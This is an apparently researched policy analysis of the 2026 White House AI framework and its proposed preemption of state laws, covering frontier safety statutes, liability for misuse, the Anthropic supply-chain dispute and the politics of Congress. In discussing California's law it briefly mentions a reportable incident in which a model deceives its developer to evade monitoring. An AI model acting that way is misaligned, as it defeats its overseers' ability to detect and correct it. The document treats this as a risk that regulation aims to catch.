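The administration's supporters and critics agree that the main target is state regulation of frontier AI developers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that welcomed the framework, expects preemption to fall mainly on rules for "large frontier AI labs and models" and to leave many other state laws untouched (*White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*). Just Security lists state safety laws for frontier developers first among those that would be preempted.

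The best known of these laws, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

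Kraus thinks a ban on regulating AI development would more likely override the law's provisions on safety plans than those on incident reports, because the plans cover work done before release, such as building safeguards and guarding against hackers. A court could strike down one set of provisions and leave the other in force, because the legislature made them severable.

The line is less clear than Kraus's division suggests. One kind of reportable incident is a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That could happen before any customer has used the model. Lawyers could argue either side of whether a duty to report it is a rule about development, because the White House has not defined "development". The clause on third parties is less of a threat to California's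 law, because the state penalizes companies for their own failures to publish, report or follow their plans.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of her state's RAISE Act a week after the framework appeared. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes it as close to California's law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and similar safety plans. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, and pay a share of the department's costs, before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Requiring a company to file papers before it develops a model is regulating AI development on almost any definition, so at least that part of the requirement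 would go.

Chilson argues for preempting such laws because a company trains a model in one state and deploys it in all of them, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the country. The two laws give him some support, since a developer that has to report to New York within 72 hours will probably organize its reporting everywhere around that deadline. But they are weak evidence of fifty conflicting regimes, because New York's legislature amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and Davis Polk advises companies to reuse the compliance work they did for California.

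### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado has replaced the AI law that Chilson, Kraus and Just Security had in mind. The 2024 act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and required businesses to assess the effects of their systems every year. Governor Jared Polis called it complex when he signed it, companies objected, and Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement that had passed both chambers by overwhelming majorities. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

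The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires disclosure. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. A landlord who uses such a tool to screen applicants must tell them beforehand. If the landlord rejects an applicant, the landlord must explain the tool's part in the decision in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The company that built the tool must give the landlord documentation that includes the tool's known limitations and the categories of data used to train it.

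Colorado's law burdens the use of AI for a lawful activity, because a landlord can lawfully screen tenants without AI and would then owe them none of these notices. Whether Congress would preempt the law under the White House's terms depends on whether that burden is undue. For some lenders it would be very light, since the law accepts the notices they already send under federal credit law if they also meet its requirements. Colorado could also argue that it enforces the statute as part of its consumer protection act, and that consumer protection is among the powers states keep. Supporters of preemption would reply that a law about automated tools is not generally applicable. The developer's paperwork raises the question of what counts as regulating development, because Colorado requires a developer to describe its training data but does not tell it how to train.

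The administration appears to count anti-bias duties as a burden. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal directed at state AI laws in July named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had repealed the ban two months earlier. Companies still object to parts of the lighter version. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups, among others, asked the state attorney general to revisit his proposed rules because they might conflict with existing laws and left little time to comply.

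Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination act would stay on either reading, because it applies to landlords whether they reject tenants by hand or with software.

### Child-abuse images and data centers

State bans on child sexual abuse material are the safest from preemption, because the White House framework explicitly protects them. If a man in Ohio uses an image model to make such material, Ohio could prosecute him just as if he had used a camera. It is less clear whether a state could act against the company that built the model. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the clause on third parties' unlawful conduct would protect a developer that failed to build in safeguards against such images, since the user is a third party.

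Minnesota has gone further and banned a type of AI product. Its law on "nudification" technology, tools that add realistic nudity to a picture of a person, took effect on 1 August with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) records that the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the company appealed. If Congress had already enacted the White House's terms, xAI could also have argued that Minnesota's law is aimed at AI and so is not generally applicable. Minnesota would have answered that it was protecting people from abuse, but its position would have been much weaker than Ohio's in the earlier example, even though both laws deal with sexual images made without the subject's consent.

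Under the zoning carve-out, a county could still keep data centers out of residential districts, because that determines "the placement of AI infrastructure." Kraus considers this perhaps the most notable of the carve-outs, because local opposition has delayed or blocked some projects. But he reads the phrase narrowly. A state might limit a data center's water use or noise without deciding where it is built, and the White House could then call the limit a regulation of AI development. Several states have considered temporary bans on all new data centers. A court might not accept such a ban as zoning, because it decides placement only by allowing none.

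In exchange for preemption, the White House offers to protect residents from higher electricity bills caused by data centers, but this protection could also take some authority from the states. State utility commissions have traditionally set residential rates, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers note that Congress might have to override some of the commissions' authority to guarantee that data centers do not push those rates up.

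### What the states would get back

Kraus concludes that the White House has not come close to proposing a federal version of every state law it wants to remove. The gap is widest for the laws most likely to go. California and New York require safety plans and incident reports, which the White House would replace with national security agencies that understand frontier models, with no public disclosure. It offers no replacement for the notices Colorado requires for rejected tenants and job applicants. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says in Government Technology's *What the New Federal AI Framework Could Mean for States* that the framework also lacks general privacy protections.

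As Chilson replies, the other six sections do offer the public something, but mainly on children, scams and electricity. That might be a good trade for someone who cares most about chatbots and teenagers, but anyone worried about a catastrophic failure at an AI company would lose the only public reporting there is.

Critics also object that states could lose their powers before federal protections are working. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat in the House, argued that states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development" (quoted in Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states*). State laws stay in force unless Congress acts, as Bregman and Mendelsohn (2026) remind companies in *Prepping For White House's Proposed AI Framework*, and Congress could pass the protections and the preemption in the same bill. But the White House did not ask Congress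 to delay preemption until the federal rules were working. A preemption clause can take effect on the day the president signs it, while federal rules can take years to write and defend in court.

California and New York had already worked out a different order, in which the state reporting duty can give way once there is a federal rule to replace it. Both states let their agencies accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. Davis Polk notes that no such federal rule exists yet. If Congress wrote one that both states accepted, it could create a uniform reporting system without preempting any state law, though each state could still refuse.

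### Who pays when a criminal uses the model

Chilson is most annoyed by the accusation that the framework gives AI companies immunity. Axios heard "echoes" of Section 230 in the clause that would stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful conduct. Section 230, a 1996 provision, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Chilson calls the comparison "exactly backward". He writes that Section 230 was tort reform because it limited indirect liability under existing legal theories. The framework would leave general tort law alone and stop state legislatures from creating new duties and rights to sue. He fears that such laws would "redirect enforcement away from bad actors and toward deep pockets".

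Suppose a fraudster uses a voice-cloning model to imitate a retired teacher's grandson, and the teacher sends $40,000 for his supposed bail. The police never find the fraudster, so the teacher sues the company that built the model.

She might sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of reasonable care, failed in that duty, and caused her loss as a result. She would argue that the company knew swindlers used its model and could, at little cost, have required proof that the owner of a voice had agreed to the copying. Negligence is general law that also applies to drivers, dentists and toy makers, so on Chilson's account Congress would not block her claim.

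She could still lose, for reasons unrelated to the framework. The company would argue that it owed no duty to a stranger who had never used its product, and that a criminal's choice caused the loss. Just Security describes developers making similar arguments in pending suits over chatbots, suicide and violence. They argue that product liability law does not cover chatbots because a chatbot is a service, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. Just Security calls this a bait-and-switch, since the industry tells legislators that general law is enough and then tells judges that it does not apply. Different companies may be making the two arguments, and a defendant is entitled to its defenses. Still, the pattern shows that preserving general law may do little to help a victim.

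The fraud was a third party's unlawful conduct involving the company's model. The White House's wording also leaves unclear whether the state penalizes the developer for that conduct if a court awards the teacher $40,000. She would argue that it does not, because the money compensates her for the company's own carelessness, and to penalize someone normally means to punish them. The company would argue that a state court, applying state law, had made it pay for a crime it did not commit.

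Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the conflict is real. Product liability law generally holds manufacturers liable for harm from a defective design when the misuse was foreseeable. The firm gives the example of a car whose brakes stop working above the speed limit. Its manufacturer could not defend itself by pointing out that the driver was breaking the law, because everybody knows that people speed. The firm found no decided case that applied this principle to an AI developer. The best-known suit, in which a mother sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's suicide, ended in a settlement. Just Security goes further and reads the clause as overriding the principle for AI altogether.

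The teacher has the stronger argument for ordinary damages, because the White House also asks Congress to let states enforce general laws "against AI developers". Punitive damages would be harder to win, because they are meant to punish.

Suppose her state has passed a voice-cloning act, which requires developers to check that a speaker has consented and lets victims of fraud sue any developer that did not. Her case becomes much easier. The legislature has already established the duty, so she only has to show that the company skipped the check and that she lost money as a result. But Chilson wants Congress to preempt this kind of law, because it is written for AI, creates a new right to sue, and makes the developer pay after someone else commits a crime. The state could reply that the act is one of the "particular laws" to prevent fraud, and that the company is paying for its own failure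 to check. That might work under the generous reading of the carve-out, but under the narrow reading she loses the claim and has to go back to negligence, where she must persuade a judge that the company owed her a duty.

She would be worse off there than if the act had never faced preemption. Courts in many states treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so preempting the act could weaken the general negligence claim that Congress meant to leave alone.

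Under a California law that Kraus quotes, a company sued over harm from AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law creates no duty and no right to sue, and only removes a defense from suits that people could already bring. Chilson's distinction between old and new liability does not settle whether the law is general tort law, which would stay, or a new AI law, which would go.

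His distinction marks a real difference from Section 230. If the fraudster had posted a fake advertisement on a social network and the teacher had sued the network for negligently leaving it up, Section 230 would probably have defeated her claim, even though negligence law is general and old. Under the framework as Chilson reads it, the same kind of claim against the AI developer would go ahead. If he has read it correctly, the critics are wrong to call it immunity. But if "penalize" covers damages, the developer would get much the same protection as the network, at least where the user broke the law.

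Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence stating that the law does not limit existing remedies, including product liability. Colorado's new AI law contains such a sentence, but the White House framework does not.

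## Reason's account and the free-market supporters' case

On the day the framework appeared, Chilson also defended it in a comment to the libertarian magazine Reason. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* reviews the seven sections more favorably than not. It presents the framework as a return to a pro-AI stance, only weeks after the administration designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk.

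That designation grew out of a contract dispute. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". On 4 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

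### Reason's praise and reservations

Reason gave the White House most credit for what it declined to do. It praised the White House's "remarkable degree of deference" to the courts on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work, and considered this unusual for the Trump administration. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal regulator, which Reason contrasted with New York's RAISE Act, which created an office for frontier developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services. Reason considered preemption perhaps the most important recommendation. It interpreted the clause on using AI for activities that are lawful without it as a "right to compute", which a New Hampshire bill would establish at state level.

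Reason's reservations mostly concern powers that officials could abuse. The White House wants Congress to build on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images of people online without their consent, including AI-generated images. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a Reason writer, had warned that an administration could easily use the law to make platforms do what it wants. The magazine also distrusts the proposal to study how AI changes the tasks within jobs. It calls the wording vague and fears that governments could use the data to prohibit or penalize AI adoption, as one New York bill would. This worry seems a little strained, because New York's legislators proposed their bill without waiting for better federal data.

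Reason noticed a conflict over digital replicas that Chilson's map of bills does not show. The White House asked Congress to keep people from abusing a right over digital replicas to stifle free speech. Reason thinks the NO FAKES Act would stifle speech because it would make platforms liable for hosting unauthorized replicas. The administration apparently saw no such conflict, since by June it was reportedly working on a Senate package that included the bill.

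The free speech section surprised Reason most. The White House asks Congress to give Americans redress when a federal agency tries to "dictate the information provided by an AI platform". The magazine found this "rather ironic" from an administration that had just tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic and punished the company for refusing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) goes further and calls the episode "the most egregious example of government jawboning in recent memory". The foundation is friendly to the administration. Dean Ball, a senior fellow there, had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, and publicly welcomed the free speech section the day it came out.

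The proposed law probably would not have helped Anthropic. Its ban on coercion would apply to demands "based on partisan or ideological agendas", and the Pentagon's lawyers would answer that the military had military reasons for wanting fewer restrictions on a product it was buying. Congress could enact the recommendation word for word and still leave the government free to do the same thing to another company.

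### "Return" or "clear continuation"

Reason calls the framework a return to a pro-AI position, which implies that the administration had left it. Reason is referring to the Anthropic designation, so it counts the designation as AI policy. On this view, a government that blacklists a leading American developer for keeping limits on its own product is not acting in a pro-AI way.

Chilson, whom the same article quotes, sees "a clear continuation of Trump's belief that America should lead in AI" by removing barriers. He can be right only if the designation is either something other than AI policy, such as a dispute between a buyer and a supplier, or too small an exception to matter. He does not say which. In his April article, he presents the framework as "the next logical step" after Trump's first term and the AI Action Plan, and never mentions Anthropic. *A Foundation to Build Upon*, from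 the Pelican Institute, a free-market think tank in Louisiana, likewise calls the framework a "natural progression" and leaves the company out.

Judges have disagreed on a similar question. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the Pentagon's designation on 26 March, six days after the framework appeared. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had issued under a different statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority reasoned that Claude's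 built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations.

The majority's account is close to the one Chilson's argument requires, and Lin's is close to Reason's. Neither ruling settles the dispute. Lin ruled against the government again in August, and that decision stayed in effect after the appeals court ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

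Even a final win for the Pentagon would only partly support Chilson's case. The judges are deciding whether the law allowed the designation, and a lawful blacklisting can still be a barrier to an American AI company. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that Trump announced the blacklisting himself, so Chilson cannot easily treat it as the Pentagon acting alone. Reason's reading takes better account of the events before 20 March. Whether "return" was the right word also depends on how long the administration kept to the position it had returned to.

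### What the other supporters argued

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute offers the most general defense. He contrasts a "try-first" policy with the "regulate-first" policy he sees in Senator Blackburn's draft bill. Under a try-first policy, companies may deploy AI without first satisfying a special AI regulator, and existing agencies deal with any problems. Thierer also argues that contradictory state laws raise costs for American companies while China competes for the lead, and he shares Chilson's fear that the strictest states would set the rules for everyone.

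Much of this depends on whether people can correct a mistake. If a landlord's screening software turns out to be biased, the landlord can stop using it and a court can compensate the rejected tenants. Trying first and correcting later makes less sense for the catastrophes that California's frontier law covers. Yet Thierer expects preemption to mainly affect rules for large frontier developers, where his argument is weakest. He could reply that such dangers are a federal responsibility, but the White House asked Congress to do very little about them.

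The Pelican Institute contrasts the framework's three pages of recommendations with an "onslaught" of state bills from Louisiana to Nebraska. This is a poor comparison, because a list of requests can be much shorter than a statute. Any bill that carried out the White House's requests would have to define "undue burden", "AI development" and many other terms. The institute also argues that the carve-outs respect federalism, but that depends on how generously a court would read "generally applicable".

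Supporters disagreed about how much Washington should do to promote AI. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026), Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, praised a plan that would remove barriers and support adoption across the economy, and wrote that Congress should have pursued this agenda all along. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance also wanted the barriers removed but opposed the support for adoption. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (2026), he objected to the grants and tax incentives for small businesses that adopt AI, arguing that a powerful technology will succeed "without the encouragement of Washington, D.C."

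McGarry's second objection is to parental attestation, which looks like the age check that collects the least data. He argues that a company would first have to establish that the adult is the child's parent or guardian, which would require intrusive evidence about both of them. He is right if the check has to be reliable. If a company may accept the word of anyone who claims to be a parent, it needs little data, but a 14-year-old could make the same claim. The White House did not say how much proof it wanted.

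The Foundation for American Innovation takes the opposite view of federal age checks. It regards age verification as one of the hardest child-safety rules to apply state by state, and expects that a national approach would improve parental controls and simplify compliance. The foundation calls the workforce section perhaps the weakest of the seven, because American training programs have a poor record and do not suit office workers, whose jobs AI may change. Unlike Reason, it recommends collecting more labor data as a modest improvement, including real-time indicators of AI's effect on employment.

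On copyright, the White House's recommendations said that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful but left the question to judges, and supporters praised different parts of that passage. Reason liked the decision to leave the question to judges. McGarry liked the statement that training is lawful, which the foundation called the view of the courts and most copyright experts. That claim was premature in March, when courts were still deciding the issue.

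The foundation's most serious criticism is that the framework includes no transparency or safety testing requirements for frontier companies and no protection for whistleblowers who work for them. California and New York already had such laws, and the foundation advised Congress to set a national standard for disclosure "sooner rather than later". TechNet, a technology trade association, took a similar position in April. Its director of federal policy, Liz O'Bagy, welcomed the framework in Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026) but argued that developers of the most advanced models should face stronger expectations on testing and security. She also wanted companies to document how they train, evaluate and monitor their systems.

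Two organizations that backed the White House wanted Congress to add some of the duties that preemption would take away from the states. The foundation still thought the framework was a reasonable "anchor for negotiations", which is close to Chilson's idea of a term sheet, and expected Congress to improve it.

### The coalition letter

Chilson cites a letter dated 24 March as evidence of broad support. Independent Women (2026) published it with the names of its signers, who urge Congress "to act now to adopt the President's national AI framework" and to follow his lead. They write that without a national standard for AI development, the United States risks losing its leadership to competitors such as China. They blame activists for a "fear-based narrative" in state legislatures, but they accept that states should keep enforcing laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

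Thirty-two people signed the letter, including Chilson for the Abundance Institute. He cites the letter in his article without mentioning that he signed it. The article and the letter also share several points, including the nearly $3 trillion of AI investment and the claim that the Biden administration acted out of fear. The letter therefore cannot serve as independent confirmation of his argument.

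The signers' request is also less careful than some of their own writing. David Williams signed as president of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance four days after McGarry published the group's objections to parental attestation and AI subsidies. The chief lobbyist of Americans for Prosperity heads the list of signers. In a January letter, Americans for Prosperity (2026) and its allies had asked for preemption with a time limit, to give Congress room to write national rules without "locking in a permanent regulatory outcome". The March letter contains no time limit or objections, names no bill, and does not explain which state laws impose an undue burden.

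Chilson describes the coalition as a mix of consumer groups, small-business advocates, taxpayer organizations and technology policy centers. The description is accurate but omits that most of the signers favor low taxes and light regulation. They include Americans for Tax Reform, Americans for Prosperity and several state think tanks, along with two technology trade associations, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. The consumer groups on the list are the American Consumer Institute and the Consumer Choice Center. The Consumer Federation of America and the National Consumers League did not sign.

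*The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, an article on the left-leaning site Truthdig, reports that the industrialist Charles Koch funds Americans for Prosperity, which spent more than $157 million to sway voters in 2024. It also names the Koch-backed Stand Together Trust as a supporter of the Foundation for American Innovation, which did not sign the letter. Chilson once worked for Stand Together and the Charles Koch Institute.

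Build American AI, another signer, has the most direct interest in the outcome. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political committee that planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections. As a nonprofit, Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, but the committee does. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the committee $12.5 million. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by August.

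R Street, which also did not sign the letter, is harder to classify. It accepts no government money and is funded by foundations, corporations and individuals. Grantable's *R Street Institute*, a profile based on tax filings, lists the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation as the institute's largest grantmaker, with $7.1 million between 2020 and 2024. Those filings show grants, so they reveal little about any gifts from technology companies.

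Donors' interests do not affect the strength of Thierer's case for trying first, but they do affect how much a count of signatures can prove. Seven of the signing organizations had already appeared in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*, along with Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz. A member of Congress could learn from the March letter that these groups still wanted a lighter national standard, but little about what anyone else wanted.

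### The pro-AI stance after April

The think tanks wrote their endorsements in March. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. Bullock writes that the administration had spent months dismissing warnings about national security risks from AI and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to preempt state safety laws. After Mythos, senior officials talked about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered making developers get a license before releasing a frontier model, much as drug companies need Food and Drug Administration approval.

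Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump was about to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May, and that the White House had invited leading AI executives to attend. Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version.

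The June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Models above a threshold are "covered frontier models", and their developers may choose to give the government access for 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out a mandatory license. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nevertheless called the order a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) warned developers that the voluntary program could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

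Chilson could fairly call this a continuation too. In March the White House had asked that national security agencies understand frontier models, and officials can hardly understand a model they have never tested. The order also kept the preference for voluntary arrangements. But having the government examine models before the public can use them moves some way from trying first, even if the companies agree to it.

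Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, a move much harder to reconcile with a pro-AI stance. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. He calls the result a de facto licensing regime, which the government improvised from powers not designed for AI and applied without due process for the company. He leaves open whether the security concern justified the decision.

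In both the Fable order and the supply chain designation, officials used a broad existing power against a single company, and no AI statute had set out in advance what the company had to do. An administration can oppose new AI regulation and still act this way. This matters for the free-market case because most of the March endorsements treated new rules as the main danger, yet a developer may find a published rule with a right of appeal easier to work under than an agency's sudden decision.

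Some of the supporters objected when the review program took shape. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration finished its rules by 1 August but showed them only to a few companies. On 9 September, R Street and Americans for Prosperity joined Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and others in asking Trump to publish the rules. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organized with the Center for Democracy and Technology, the signers warned that early access to a model brings the power to keep it from the public. They also feared that secret rules would favor the largest AI companies over smaller and open-source developers.

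The White House's position on preemption changed least. Knapp (2026) wrote in *Congress needs an AI framework now* that in August the White House was still exploring ways to block some state AI laws and had reportedly discussed pairing them with other priorities. Knapp works for a group that favors AI safety laws and considered the effort a mistake, so he had no reason to overstate the administration's consistency.

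Trump's remarks in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he would accept light duties and reject heavy ones, but he did not say where he would draw the line. A committee deciding whether to require safety tests would have found more guidance in the June order, which at least specified 30 days and no license, than in the March framework.

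## The House Republican leaders' endorsement and what it committed them to

House Republican leaders endorsed the framework on the morning the White House released it. *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy* (Salcedo, 2026) reported their emailed statement at 10:33 a.m. Washington time. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise signed it with three committee chairs: Brett Guthrie of Energy and Commerce, Jim Jordan of Judiciary, and Brian Babin of Science, Space, and Technology.

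### What the leaders promised

The full statement, in the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), is four sentences long. The leaders write that "Congress must take action" if the country is to benefit from AI and beat China. They thank the administration for "a roadmap to pursue legislation" that would give innovators "much-needed certainty" while protecting consumers and children online. They end by saying they hope to work "across the aisle" with Democrats to pass "a national framework".

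The House Republican leaders promised to act and to look for Democratic votes. They named no bill and gave no date, although the White House had spoken of the coming months. Their statement does not use the word "preemption" or refer to state law. "Certainty" may be a polite substitute, since companies that complain of uncertainty about AI rules usually mean differing state laws. But Congress could also give companies certainty by writing clear federal duties without preempting state law.

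The leaders also wrote "a national framework", which need not mean the White House's. The committee's introduction to the statement goes further, describing the five as "committing to act" on the administration's framework. Salcedo's summary also describes them as working to enact it. The leaders could have met the literal terms of their own statement by passing a child-safety bill with Democratic help, as they did in June.

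Johnson and Scalise still supported preemption. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* describes House Republican leaders pressing for it in the defense bill for a week in late 2025. Johnson and Scalise probably left the word out of their endorsement because they were asking for Democratic cooperation in the same paragraph.

### What the five signers control

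As Speaker, Johnson has a great deal of power over whether a bill gets a vote. He chooses the Republican members of the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major bills, and Scalise, the majority leader, sets the floor schedule. Without their consent, a bill's supporters would normally need 218 members to sign a petition to force a vote.

House rules send bills to committees by subject. When several committees share a bill, the Speaker decides how long those other than the primary committee may keep it. This can become unwieldy, and *All referred bills*, from wtfvote.us, lists one measure in the current Congress that went to 21 committees. A bill covering all seven sections of the framework would also have gone to several committees, so it mattered that three of their chairs had already signed the endorsement.

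Axios (2026) reported that Guthrie's committee, Energy and Commerce, and its Senate counterpart, the Commerce Committee, would have primary jurisdiction over any AI proposal. Guthrie's spokesman called the House committee "the tip of the spear". It handles consumer protection, telecommunications and energy, so its remit covers most of what the White House wanted on child safety and electricity bills. Roll Call noted that the child-safety section roughly followed an approach the committee had just taken, so Guthrie had little reason to object to it.

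Jordan's committee covers copyright, digital replicas and the antitrust exemption that collective licensing would need. It could also claim jurisdiction over the White House's proposal to let Americans seek redress from the government for censorship. Its subcommittee on courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet held a hearing on state AI laws in September 2025. StateScoop reported that all four expert witnesses agreed, to varying degrees, that the country needed a federal framework.

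Babin's share of the framework's requests is smaller and less disputed. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists ten bipartisan AI bills that the committee approved in June 2026. They include bills on AI-ready federal data and AI education, both subjects in the framework. Other requests fall to committees whose chairs did not sign the endorsement. Tax incentives for small businesses would go to Ways and Means, and apprenticeships to Education and Workforce.

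### From an endorsement to a law

If Guthrie had turned the framework into a bill the next morning, his committee would have held a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it, and other committees would have considered their parts. Johnson and Scalise could then have brought the bill to the floor, where it would have needed only a simple majority to pass. The five signers could have done most of the work up to that point themselves, as long as their own members supported them.

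They had no such control in the Senate. Senators can keep debating most bills until 60 of them vote to stop, so 41 can block one. The newsletter item *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) calculated that Republicans would need at least seven Democrats, which assumes that every Republican votes yes. But Majority Leader John Thune told Politico in March that many of his members worried about "trampling state's rights" (Haslett and Miller, *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress*, 2026). Both chambers would also have had to pass identical text before Trump could sign it.

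Republicans can avoid the 60-vote requirement through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority, as they did with the 2025 tax bill. But the Byrd Rule requires the provisions of such a bill to be mainly about the budget. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, told Fortune (2025) that the original ten-year moratorium looked to him like a policy change and was unlikely to qualify. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money, which made it easier to defend as a budget measure.

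That route would have split the exchange that Chilson and Kratsios describe. Republicans could perhaps have made preemption a condition on federal grants again, but age checks and safety features for chatbots are regulations with little connection to the budget. The states would have lost powers in the budget bill while the public waited for those protections in a separate bill, which would still have needed 60 Senate votes.

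The annual defense bill also needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, but its supporters can count on members' reluctance to vote against military funding. That reluctance was not enough to pass preemption in 2025. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had procedural concerns about adding preemption to his bill, so House leaders faced resistance from one of their own chairs before any senator voted.

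### How other lawmakers answered

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress, posted that he applauded the White House's "continued leadership" (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota, who sits on Guthrie's committee, said the White House had struck "the right balance" and that she was excited to move a national framework forward (Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak, *Fedorchak applauds White House AI framework*, 2026).

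Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was also supportive but had his own AI framework. A committee spokesperson told Axios that the committee looked forward to working with the White House on priorities "like those outlined in" Cruz's framework. Haslett and Miller reported that Cruz, Thune and the White House were working on a bill, and that Cruz hoped to have something ready by the end of April. Thune had suggested combining it with the Kids Online Safety Act to attract Democrats.

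Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who co-sponsors that act, called the 20 March framework "pathetic and a non-starter" and said Democrats would block it in the Senate, according to Davidson (2026), in *Trump AI directive could spur congressional action on data centers*. But the framework did not include his bill, and Thune's idea of a package containing it remained untested.

The most encouraging Democratic response came a week later from Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee. She said the White House "identifies key areas to address" and that she was committed to "a federal standard that works". *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* treated this as the first credible sign that bipartisan talks were possible, because Cantwell had led the Democrats' negotiations during both failed preemption attempts. But she endorsed none of the White House's provisions,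 and she said a good standard would include assurance that AI is safe and reliable, a subject on which the White House had asked for little.

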